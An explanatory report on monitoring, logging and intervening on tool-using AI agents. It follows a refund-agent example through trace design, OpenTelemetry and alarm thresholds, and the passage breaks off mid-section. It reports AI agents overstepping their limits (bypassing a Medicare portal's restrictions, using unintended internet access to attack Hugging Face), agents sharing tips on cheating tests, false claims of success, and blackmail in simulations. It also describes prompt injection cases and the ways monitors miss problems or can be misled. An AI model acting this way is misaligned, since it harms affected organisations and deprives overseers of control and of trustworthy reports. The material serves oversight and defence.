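# Overseeing AI agents: identifying problems, diagnosing their causes and intervening

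## What it takes to oversee an agent that acts through tools

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, which outside software carries out, and using the result to choose the next one. Businesses use agents to write code, search the web and answer customers. Whoever oversees an agent has to notice when the work is going wrong, find out why, and stop, reverse or correct it. The agent has often acted before anyone can judge its output, whereas a chatbot's reader can judge an answer before acting on it.

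### The loop, step by step

A customer writes to an online shop's AI customer-service agent that her $40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. Before the model produces anything, the software around it assembles a text containing the shop's instructions, the complaint and a description of each tool the agent may use. In most current systems, according to *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model then picks a tool from the descriptions and writes a structured request, known as a tool call, which a separate program executes.

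The first call here looks up the customer's orders. The program returns a list, the software adds it to the text, and the model reads the longer text and chooses its next step. It looks up the refund policy, which covers goods that arrive damaged if the customer reports the damage within 30 days. It then calls the refund tool with an order number and an amount, which takes $40 from the shop's account, and calls the e-mail tool to tell the customer. Finally, it writes a closing note, which ends the run. The run is everything from the complaint to that note, and its stored record is called the trace.

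*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. The refund run includes all three: two look-ups, a payment and an e-mail. Researchers test such agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks, and on its successor, τ²-bench. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes τ²-bench as supplying a written policy, some tools that only read and some that change records. In some of its tasks, the correct behaviour is to refuse.

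Agents now seem to use mostly tools that change things. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, an op-ed calling for better monitoring, report that the share of "action" tools (those that edit files, run code or move money) rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. These figures come from Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, and are shares of usage, estimated from downloads, rather than of the number of tools published. Of the 177,436 published tools in the dataset, only 36% are action tools, while about half only read data.

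The estimate is rough. Stein had download data for 3,854 of 19,388 tool servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. Downloads measure installations rather than how often agents call a tool, and Stein credits each installation to every tool on the server. Stein notes that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software and IT work also makes up 90% of the server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service together make up 5%, so a refund agent is not typical. Still, the direction of change looks solid. Among tools from registered companies, the action share rose even further, from 21% to 71%, and the number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

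A second trend in the same data makes an overseer's work harder. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An overseer who sees a call to a refund tool knows what the agent is about to do, but a mouse click in a browser could have many different effects.

### Why checking the answer is not enough

Suppose the customer has two recent orders, the kettle and a $400 coffee machine, and the agent copies the coffee machine's order number from the list instead of the kettle's. Every later step is correct for that order. The coffee machine also arrived within 30 days, so the policy check passes. The refund matches the price on the order, and the e-mail is courteous. A reviewer who reads only the closing note, which reports a refund in line with policy, would not see the mistake.

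Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, describe the general pattern, in which an error at one step constrains the reasoning two steps later, influences the choice of tool two steps after that, and surfaces as a failure only at the seventh step. They argue that explaining why the agent chose a particular action at one step does not explain why the whole run failed. For the refund agent, the explanation of the refund call would be that the order qualified and the amount matched, which is accurate but does not help explain the failure.

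Small error rates also compound over a long run. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct and the steps are independent, a run of five steps is free of errors 90% of the time, a run of twenty steps 67% and a run of fifty 36%. Real steps are not independent, because an agent reads the results of its own actions and can sometimes catch a mistake, or build on it. The calculation therefore only illustrates why long runs need more watching than short ones.

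An agent that completes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. Cao and colleagues had three models attempt each τ-bench task four times. In the retail tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single attempts but succeeded in all four attempts on only 58% of tasks. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from 61% to 31%. If GPT-5's attempts had been independent, its rate would have dropped to 39%, so its failures evidently cluster in certain tasks, which should make their causes a little easier to find.

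A check on the refund agent's closing note also comes too late to stop the payment, which the agent made two steps earlier, or the e-mail. The shop may recover the money, but sending the e-mail is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can fully undo its effect. Stein cites working agents that mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients, and attributes these mistakes to tools that allowed irreversible actions. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

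An overseer could ignore the closing note and instead check the end state, to see whether the right amount was refunded for the right order. This would catch the coffee machine case. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a check misses. They ran seven models on 120 simulated customer-service tasks in banking, healthcare and four other regulated fields, and graded every run twice, once on the final state of the records and once on whether the agent had followed the required procedure. In one of their examples, two agents file the same bank dispute, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs her complaint in writing and where to send it, as US rules require in that situation. Of 840 runs, 582 reached the right end state, but 466 of those (80.1%) failed the procedural check.

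In that experiment, 329 of the 466 runs failed solely on a language model's judgment. The model agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 runs, though the researchers had used those same runs to tune it. Cao and colleagues report a comparable gap on τ-bench, where between 27% and 78% of the reported successes included a violation, such as a misstated policy or an invented detail. Their judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the agents under test. It would be a mistake to apply either figure to a particular shop's agent, but on both benchmarks, which have different rules, a correct end state was weak evidence of a sound run.

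### Identification, diagnosis and intervention

Identification means establishing that a run is going wrong or has gone wrong. Diagnosis means establishing why, well enough to predict what change would have prevented it. Intervention is an action by the overseer that changes the outcome, such as blocking a call, halting the run, reversing a payment or repairing the agent.

This definition of diagnosis requires more than some others. *DiLLS* (2026), which concerns tools for debugging multi-agent systems, defines diagnosis as identifying the location and cause of a failure. A developer can confidently name both and be wrong, but a colleague can test a prediction about what would have prevented the failure.

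Identification, diagnosis and intervention can each succeed without the other two, as the refund agent shows. In one shop, an alert fires because the agent has refunded $400 on a complaint about a $40 kettle, but the alert reaches a person an hour after the payment and nobody can explain the error. Only identification has worked. In a second shop, a customer points out the error, and an engineer studies a single trace and correctly works out that the order list shows numbers without product names. However, the shop's monitor still misses the same error in other runs, and nobody with the authority to change the list does so. A third shop has capped refunds at $100. The intervention succeeds because the cap blocks the payment, even though no one has noticed or understood the error, but the cap will also block the next legitimate $400 refund.

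*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends keeping separate records of the diagnosis, the proposed change, the authorized execution and the verified recovery. The advice concerns agents that help administrators keep shared research facilities running, but it also applies to other agents that act through tools. A repair command can finish without restoring the service, and a diagnosis can be useful even when the agent or person who made it has no permission to change anything.

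Other authors divide the work differently. Wang and colleagues borrow four stages from ordinary software operations: monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause analysis and resolution. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, divides observation into collecting evidence, supporting inspection, detecting anomalies and locating faults, and treats intervention during a run separately. Srikumar and Nguyen describe observing agents, detecting failures and intervening, but have no separate stage for finding the cause. The division into identifying, diagnosing and intervening is one useful scheme among these. Its main advantage is that it separates diagnosis, which an overseer can sometimes skip, from the other two.

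### Stopping a run and preventing the next failure

Stopping a run doesn't require a diagnosis. An employee who sees the $400 refund coming can halt the agent without knowing what went wrong. But some of the runs halted on so little evidence will have been fine. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* recommends a response in proportion to the evidence, because automatic blocking can interrupt legitimate work and delay can let harm continue.

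Preventing a recurrence usually requires a diagnosis. The shop can crudely avoid the need for one by taking the refund tool away and passing every refund to a clerk, which removes the problem whatever its cause but also makes the agent much less useful. Any more selective fix depends on the cause, and the same $400 refund can have at least four different causes.

The refund agent may have had the right goal and the right instructions but mixed up two order numbers. The repair could be as simple as printing product names next to the order numbers. Digital Today, a Korean technology outlet, reports a more expensive mistake at a beverage maker, where an AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production until the company had hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

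The agent may instead have misread an instruction. Say the kettle was part of a $400 order, and the policy tells staff to "refund the order" when something arrives broken. The shop meant only the broken item, but the agent refunded everything. Better wording fixes this problem but would not have fixed the mixed-up numbers. An agent can also misread what a customer says. Cao and colleagues score separately whether an agent respects a customer's stated preferences and correctly interprets what she tells it.

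A third possibility is manipulation by outside content. The sender has planted a line in the complaint claiming that a supervisor has approved refunds on all open orders, and the agent treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a web page with hidden text directing Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, to go to a user's banking site and extract the login details. Stein notes that such an attack requires the agent to come across the text and to have a tool that can do the damage. The shop can act on both conditions, but clearer policy wording would not be much of a defence.

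Finally, the agent may understand the policy correctly but pursue an aim that conflicts with that of the people it works for. Zhu and colleagues trace such cases to training objectives that leave out constraints people take for granted. If a developer had trained the refund agent to maximise customer ratings, overpaying would be a good way to raise them. The evidence for this cause is thinner than for the others. Stein cites production incidents as evidence of mistakes, but the evidence for misaligned aims comes from simulations in which agents blackmailed their users. Fixing this would mean retraining or replacing the model, since better instructions do little for an agent that already understood the original ones.

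The four causes overlap. An agent that obeys a planted instruction has, in a sense, also misread whose instructions count. The causes are still worth distinguishing because they need different repairs, and the agent's outward behaviour seldom shows which repair applies. Digital Today reports that Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. That behaviour alone could have any of the four causes.

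### What engineers already know, and where it stops helping

Engineers call a very similar sequence fault detection, isolation and recovery. On a spacecraft, software compares a gyroscope's readings with those of other sensors, detects a disagreement, isolates the gyroscope as the faulty part and switches to a spare. Engineers have also long allowed for stopping without a diagnosis. If the software cannot isolate the fault, the craft goes into a safe mode, keeps its solar panels towards the sun and waits for instructions from the ground.

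Control theory adds two conditions for oversight to work. A system is observable if its outputs over some period are enough to determine its internal state, and controllable if some series of inputs can bring it from any state to any other. For a linear system with known equations, an engineer can check each condition by computing the rank of a matrix. Nobody has such equations for a language model choosing its next tool call, and an overseer may read an entire trace and still not know what state the model was in.

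*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a newer branch of safety engineering that treats a whole organisation as a control structure and an accident as a loss of control within it. An AI system can be both controlled and a controller in such a structure. The shop's staff control the refund agent, for example, and the agent controls payments. Barrett and colleagues write that traditional hazard analysis works best where behaviour is mostly deterministic, objectives are explicit and stable, and engineers can trace a failure to a broken component. AI systems may violate many of these conditions, and harm can follow even when every component behaves as intended. In the case of the misread policy, the order database, the refund tool and the e-mail tool all worked correctly.

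Randomness also complicates repair. Wang and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, engineers who know the place and cause of a fault can fix it by a deterministic procedure. With agents, they expect a long process of repeated testing. If the refund agent picks the wrong order one time in ten, a single clean run after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because nine runs in ten were clean before it. It would take 29 clean runs in a row before the chance of an unrepaired agent doing the same fell below 5%.

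Wang and colleagues consider agents easier to manage than conventional systems in one respect. Software can save a checkpoint of the agent's memory and environment at each step, so operators can return to an earlier state and continue from there. For the refund agent, a checkpoint could cover the conversation and the shop's order database, but not the money already in the customer's bank account or the e-mail already in her inbox.

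## Recording what the agent did

Identifying a problem and diagnosing its cause both start from the trace. The software around an agent holds much of the necessary information during the run, but that information can be lost afterwards unless someone stores it.

### A short trace, and what each field is for

The shortened trace below shows the coffee machine mistake. At the top, the software recorded the model version, version 12 of the shop's instructions, the full complaint and the agent's permissions at the time (refunds up to $500 and e-mails to customers). It also stored a link to an earlier run in which a mail-sorting agent passed on the complaint.

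| Step | Reasoning text | Tool call | Result | Shop's systems afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the customer's orders | Look up orders, customer 318 | 7713, delivered 2 September, $400; 7731, delivered 9 September, $40 | Unchanged |
| 2 | Check the rule on damage | Look up policy, "damaged goods" | Full refund if the customer reports damage within 30 days | Unchanged |
| 3 | Order 7713 arrived within 30 days, so it qualifies | Refund order 7713, $400 | Paid | Order 7713 marked "refunded"; account down $400 |
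| 4 | Tell the customer | E-mail customer 318 (full text stored) | Sent | One e-mail sent |
| 5 | Finish | None | Closing note: "Refunded the damaged item in line with policy" | Unchanged |

A reader can find the error in a minute by comparing the complaint with the order list. But each missing field would leave some question about the run unanswered.

Without the arguments of the refund call, the trace would show a refund but not which order it was for, so a mistake by the agent would look the same as a mistake by the payment system. Without the result of the first look-up, nobody could tell whether the agent miscopied the number or the list itself was wrong.

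To tell the possible causes apart, an engineer needs the complaint to check whether the sender planted an instruction in it, and the policy as it stood that day to check whether the agent misread it. A shop that stores only a link to its current policy loses the earlier version as soon as someone edits the page.

If the model version is missing, an engineer who cannot reproduce the mistake doesn't know whether the fault is gone or she is testing a different model. The reasoning text shows whether the agent considered order 7731. It is weaker evidence than the other fields because a model's written reasoning may not match what determined its choice.

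The permissions show whether the agent broke a limit or the shop never set one. An engineer needs the state of the shop's systems to know what there is to reverse, because a tool can return "paid" for a transfer that later fails. To run the task again, the engineer also needs the state from before the mistake.

The link to the other agent matters if the error started with that agent. If the mail-sorting agent had shortened the complaint to "item arrived damaged, wants refund", the refund agent would never have seen the word "kettle", and its own trace would not show why. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in a paper on making the use of AI agents visible to outsiders, warn that no methods exist for determining when an agent has created further agents.

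Agents can also cooperate through channels that nobody planned. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents turned a public wiki into a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in the company's tests. Other OpenAI agents did the same with an internal file-sharing service during a test of hacking skills. Each agent's trace might show little more than an edit or an upload, so an investigator would have to compare many traces to see the cooperation.

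### How much to keep, and for how long

Storing everything is the simplest policy, but a careless design wastes storage. The model reads the whole text so far at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 4 kilobytes, the final text is 200 kilobytes, but a system that saves the full input at every step stores about 5.1 megabytes, roughly 25 times as much. The system can avoid this duplication by saving each piece once and referring to it at later steps.

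The alternative is to store only a sample of runs. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 complaints a day and refunds the wrong order in five of them. If the shop keeps one run in a hundred, it will store a faulty run about once every 20 days. If a customer reports a wrong refund, there is a 99% chance that her run wasn't stored. Sampling works well for estimating how often the agent looks up the policy, but poorly for investigating an incident.

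A sensible compromise is to keep every run that includes a refund and sample the rest. Chan and colleagues also mention logs that cover only actions above a certain significance. But someone has to decide in advance which actions are significant. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal while researching public spending on medicines. A rule that kept only payments, edits and messages might well have discarded that run because it would have counted as reading.

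The same case shows why it matters how long traces are kept. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI's reviewers found the activity in mid-August. That was at least six weeks after it happened, so a company that deleted its traces after 30 days would have had nothing to find. Some harms take far longer to show. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period, where bias may be apparent only across many companies. They conclude that logs may have to be kept for a significant time after the agent is no longer in use.

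Privacy is a reason to record less. The refund agent's traces contain names, complaints and purchases, and Chan and colleagues note that data protection law may treat such logs as personal data. Some business customers also want no logs. As of 2024, one no-logging offer from Google still kept logs for 72 hours.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting who can see the records as well as what is collected. Depending on its level of access, a party might see only summary statistics, records with names removed, or full records, and it might have to give a compelling reason for each request. In the shop, engineers could work with traces that have names removed and open the full trace only when a customer disputes a refund. Free text may still identify a customer after her name is removed, because she may describe her circumstances in the complaint.

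### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own trace can damage the evidence, by accident or on purpose. The usual remedy is for the program that executes the tool calls to write the trace and store it where the agent has no access. The program can also add a hash to each entry, a short code computed from that entry and the previous entry's code. Anyone who later changes an entry has to recompute its code and every code after it to hide the change, and the latest code will then no longer match a copy kept elsewhere.

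A second record kept by another organization is even better. Chan and colleagues point out that the companies providing the agent's tools can also keep logs. For example, the shop's payment processor has its own list of refunds, which neither the agent nor the shop's staff can change.

People can also destroy evidence while repairing a system. OpenAI writes that its security team removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the file-sharing service the agents had been using, and that the rebuild also cleared the agents' message board. Anyone responding to an incident should therefore copy the affected system before repairing it.

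### OpenTelemetry and the search for a shared format

A company that buys software from several vendors will have records in different formats unless the vendors agree on one. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many engineers already use to record what ordinary software does, is developing a shared format for AI systems.

An OpenTelemetry trace is a tree of spans. A span is one timed operation, with a name, a start time, an end time, a set of labelled values and the identifier of the span above it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. Each model request gets its own span, which the *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* name after the operation and the model. The refund run would therefore appear as one agent span with nine spans below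 it, five for model requests and four for tool calls.

None of these spans is designed to record the permissions in force or the balance of the shop's account, so the shop would have to add them itself. The text may also be missing, because users have to opt in to recording content, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, an unofficial course page. Without opting in, the shop can see that the refund tool ran after two look-ups and how long each step took, but it cannot read the complaint.

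The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, found no public timeline for making them stable as of May 2026. Greptime lists changes in five successive versions, including a new layout for the chat history and a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and that this repository had no official release by 21 August.

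OpenTelemetry asks the makers of existing recording software to keep writing the same version of its conventions by default and to let users opt in to the newest one. This keeps old dashboards working, but two products that both follow OpenTelemetry can store the provider under different field names. An organization can use the format now, but if it plans to keep traces for years, it should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

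### Identifying agents to outsiders

The shop's traces don't help a bank or website that doesn't know it is dealing with an agent. Chan and colleagues' paper, an early set of policy proposals for this problem, combines agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a marker on an agent's outputs, such as a line in the header of a request to a bank. It may show only that an agent is involved, or it may identify which one. The company running the agent could attach an "agent card" that lists who built and operates the agent, which tools it can use and how it performed in safety tests. A regulator who received reports of a scam could then match the identifier to the card and ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

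Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and doesn't require stored records. For example, a chat service can delete an abusive message without keeping the conversation. But real-time monitoring catches only problems that a person or program can recognise immediately. Chan and colleagues propose activity logs for investigating other problems afterwards.

They suggest that banks and other services could enforce the use of identifiers by refusing agents that lack them, though an agent might get round this by using a website the way a person does. They do not call for immediate adoption, partly because the same measures would make it easier for governments and companies to watch people through their agents.

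Progress since then has been uneven. OpenTelemetry now has a draft logging format, and OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring, according to TechSpot. But a missing identifier can still leave the victim of an attack unable to tell whose agent was involved. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

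An identifier might have settled the question at once, but only if OpenAI's software had attached one to everything the agents sent. The agents had found internet access that OpenAI did not intend them to have, and traffic sent that way could easily have carried no identifier. Identifiers are therefore most reliable for agents that stay within their limits. According to Fortune, OpenAI argues that the industry also lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents afterwards.

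### What it costs to search the records afterwards

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began searching its training and testing records for other cases. Zahn quotes the company's update of 30 September 2026, which puts the records at about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and the cost at "over half a million dollars a day" for about 7,000 specialised AI chips. TechSpot gives the same figures. They all come from OpenAI, but the cost is plausible because it works out at about $3 per chip per hour.

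At that rate the search costs at least $15 million a month, and OpenAI expects it to take months, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. If it took three months, the total would be about $45 million, or 90 cents per gigabyte. The models probably don't read every gigabyte closely, because a broad search comes first. Three rounds of AI review then narrow the results before human investigators look at each case.

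OpenAI's search is expensive partly because no label marks the runs in which an agent bypassed a website's access controls without authorization, so a model or a person has to read the text and judge. An ordinary database can list every refund above $100 within seconds, because the amount is a labelled value. To find every refund in which the agent had misread the complaint, the shop would also need a model or a person to read the text. But with 1,000 runs a day of 20 kilobytes each, it would have only about 7 gigabytes a year to search.

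By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. A notice does not mean that the agents obtained private data. After a month of searching, the company had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. But the search was slow to help those affected, and the Australian agencies learned only in September of activity from June.

### Signs of a bad record

A team can test its records by picking a finished run at random and asking a colleague who wasn't involved to reconstruct what the agent read, what it changed and which policy applied. If the colleague has to guess, the records are missing something an investigator will need.

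Some logs contain only the agent's own summaries, a fault that is easier to overlook. The refund agent's closing note gave no sign of the mistake, and in a log of such notes, failed runs would look like successes. If entries lack order numbers, amounts or times, or if the log never shows a failure, it may be made up of summaries. Summaries are useful for finding a run quickly, as long as the trace is available to check them against.

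Sometimes the evidence exists but does not reach the people who need it. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board. OpenAI writes that the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders who handled the incident the company detected on 5 July.

Recording can also stop without anyone noticing. In February 2026, a missing setting kept OpenAI from writing some of its audit logs, which record activity on customers' accounts and are not agent traces. OpenAI opened an incident only after customers reported the problem (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers fixed the fault in just over two hours but could not obtain a full history of the changes for the affected period and had to fill the gap from other data. The refund shop could catch a similar failure by checking the payment processor's list every night for refunds that have no trace.

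## Detecting a problem and setting the alarm threshold

A monitor is a person, rule or model that examines an agent's runs and raises alerts. To prevent the $400 coffee machine refund, a monitor would have had to raise its alert after the model wrote the refund call and before the payment went out. A nightly review of stored traces could have detected the refund only after the shop had paid it.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report with authors from OpenAI, Microsoft, Stanford and other organisations, argues for monitoring agents while they run. It defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that flags anomalies in an agent's behaviour as it happens and either halts the agent or passes the case to a person. The need for it depends on the stakes of the agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what the agent's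 design allows it to do (its "affordances").

By these criteria, the refund agent needs close monitoring. It handles personal and payment data, which the report classifies as high stakes. It also transfers money and sends messages, which the report lists as irreversible actions. Having only a few fixed tools lowers its risk, because an agent that freely combines tools and remembers earlier sessions is more likely to fail in subtle or cascading ways. Because no single check catches everything, Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

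All this monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. They would monitor an agent heavily if it runs compliance checks on loan applications and lightly if it summarises meeting notes.

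A shop can calculate an alarm threshold from an action's stakes and reversibility. Suppose a clerk's check of one refund costs $2 and always catches a mistake. Checking a $400 refund that the shop could never recover is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%, because 0.5% of $400 is $2. If the shop could recover $360 of a wrong payment, it would lose only $40, so the check would be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake were above 5%. The same level of suspicion can therefore justify an alert on one action but not on another. The calculation doesn't help much with harms that have no price, such as a leaked medical record.

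### What each kind of monitor reads and misses

Fixed rules on tool calls need the least computation of any monitor. In OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's coding agent, Codex, may contact expected internet addresses but not blocked ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. A rule gives the same result for the same call every time, but it covers only what its author foresaw. The refund agent's $400 payment, for example, went through because the limit was $500.

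Rules that check the wording of a tool call give weak protection when the tool can do almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed every command that runs code in a language such as Python, which permits nearly everything, since a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere.

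A rule can also compare an agent's answer with the data it received. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested a program that uses the tool results from a run to recompute the total the agent stated. It caught 60% of failed runs. When the program also checked that the agent had made every required call, it caught 96% and flagged none of 63 sound runs. Such checks suit tasks with known steps and figures to recompute. They would not have flagged the coffee machine refund, because the agent made every required call and $400 was the correct price for the order it had chosen.

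Statistical anomaly detection needs no list of forbidden actions. Dubey's version learns from sound runs only. At each step it predicts measurements of the next one, such as the type of action, the response time and a numerical summary of the text, and it treats the prediction error as surprise. It then keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

Here z(t) is the surprise at step t compared with sound runs, and κ is a fixed allowance that the monitor subtracts at each step. Suppose κ is 0.5 and the alarm level is 3. An ordinary step, with a surprise of 0, lowers the total towards zero. If the surprise stays at 1, the total rises by 0.5 per step and reaches the alarm level after six steps, even though no single step looks alarming.

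Across nine sets of runs with real tools, this monitor caught between 48% and 100% of the cases where an agent got stuck in a loop. It caught between 0% and 20% of the cases where someone had slipped the agent a wrong document. An agent that works from the wrong document or refunds the wrong order behaves much as it would with the right one.

The monitor also needs refitting for each deployment, so a team that switches to a new model should expect to recalibrate it before relying on its alarms again. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and applied it to another doing the same tasks, it raised false alarms on 75% of sound runs. Given one failed and one sound run, it ranked the failed run as riskier only 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. Refitting it on the new model's runs raised that figure to 88.5%.

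A language model can judge whether an action makes sense, which neither rules nor statistics do well. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor is a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and judges each call before it runs. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent's justifications cannot influence the monitor. It also removes tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive in them.

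When Anthropic added the agent's text and the tool results to the monitor's input, the monitor got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The restriction can hide evidence of a problem from the monitor. In the refund agent's case, the monitor would see a complaint about a kettle and a call to refund order 7713 for $400. The amount might look odd, but without the order list the monitor could not tell that order 7713 was for a coffee machine. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined had a different cause, though. The monitor recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the monitor took this as permission to overwrite the project's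 history.

Reading a whole conversation can mislead a model too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines τ²-bench runs in which the agent falsely claimed success, for example by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when no refund existed. This happened in 616 of 1,730 failed runs. Advani tested whether five models, using several prompts, could tell these false successes from genuine ones. Given one of each, even the best combination of model and prompt ranked them correctly no more than 65% of the time, and supplying the full task specification did not help. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work.

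A simple classifier trained on word frequencies scored 83% on tasks that were not in its training data. However, the training data came from the same benchmark, and Advani had labelled the false successes by the wording of their closing messages. A shop can check refunds more easily by looking for the payment on the payment processor's list. An independent check of the outcome seems to matter a great deal in general. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result, only 3% of failures were false successes, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. Advani cautions that more such settings are needed to establish the cause.

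A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) as well as its actions may catch a harmful plan before the agent carries it out. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for this kind of monitoring. Anthropic considers reading the reasoning complementary to reading actions. An agent may write reasoning that conceals its purpose but still attempt something that an action monitor blocks, or its reasoning may reveal a bad purpose while its actions look harmless.

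Honest mistakes are harder to find by reading an agent's reasoning, because the reasoning contains no bad purpose. The refund agent correctly wrote that order 7713 qualified because it had arrived within 30 days. To catch the mistake, a monitor would have had to notice that the agent never considered the other order. The method also depends on how much a model's reasoning reveals, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, harder to monitor. Developers with access to a model's internal computations can also monitor those.

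Some problems are visible only across several steps. For example, a $100 cap on each refund would not stop an agent from giving the same customer ten refunds of $40. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for coding agents that covers the whole run so far. A program draws the run as a graph, with a point for each distinct action and lines showing the order of events, so an agent that repeats itself keeps returning to the same points. The program also labels each action as finding the bug, changing the code or testing the change, and compares the result with known bad patterns. This takes less than ten milliseconds and requires no language model.

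The patterns are a more reliable sign of poor work than of failure. In one pair of runs, one agent repeated a failed edit and the other submitted its repair without running any tests, yet both fixed the bug. Halting every run with a bad pattern would stop some that were going to succeed. Liu and colleagues' monitor instead sends the agent a diagnostic message and, where it can, takes the run back to an earlier step.

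### OpenAI's reviewer for its coding agents

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI uses on its staff's coding agents. The coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but by default cannot reach the internet. When Codex requests permission to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent called Auto-review approves or refuses the request.

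In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

These counts show how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but not how many problems it misses. Some of the 713 approvals may have been mistakes, and Auto-review never examined the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. OpenAI used artificial cases to estimate recall, the share of real problems that a monitor flags. Auto-review refused 90.3% of the cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, for example by transferring data the user had not meant to share.

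OpenAI's headline result is that Auto-review caught 99.3% of prompt injection attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of the additional misses were not serious, and its researchers often agreed with the approvals. Its testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee and recommend other monitoring alongside it, including of the chain of thought.

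### From false alarms per step to alerts per day

A false alarm rate can be measured per step or per run. The rate per run can be much higher, because a long run gives the monitor many chances to be wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm on at least one step of a safe run.

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 agent runs a day, each with 60 steps, and one run in 1,000 is bad. Its monitor flags 90% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of sound steps. Each day, it flags nine of the ten bad runs. If false alarms at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one in a sound run is 1 − 0.999^60, or 5.8%, so the monitor also wrongly flags about 582 of the 9,990 sound runs.

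Precision, the share of alerts that are real problems, is then 9 out of 591, or 1.5%. If a person needs ten minutes to review each alert, the day's alerts take 98 hours. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in 67,000 steps.

A second check on the flagged runs helps a lot. Suppose it clears 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. About 29 false and 8 true alerts then remain, so precision rises to 22%, while recall falls to 81%. Reviewing them takes about six hours.

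But false alarms are rarely independent. A customer who writes in an unusual style may trigger an alarm at every step of her run, and the shop would count these as one alert. The table shows how much this matters when the false alarm rate per step stays at 0.1%.

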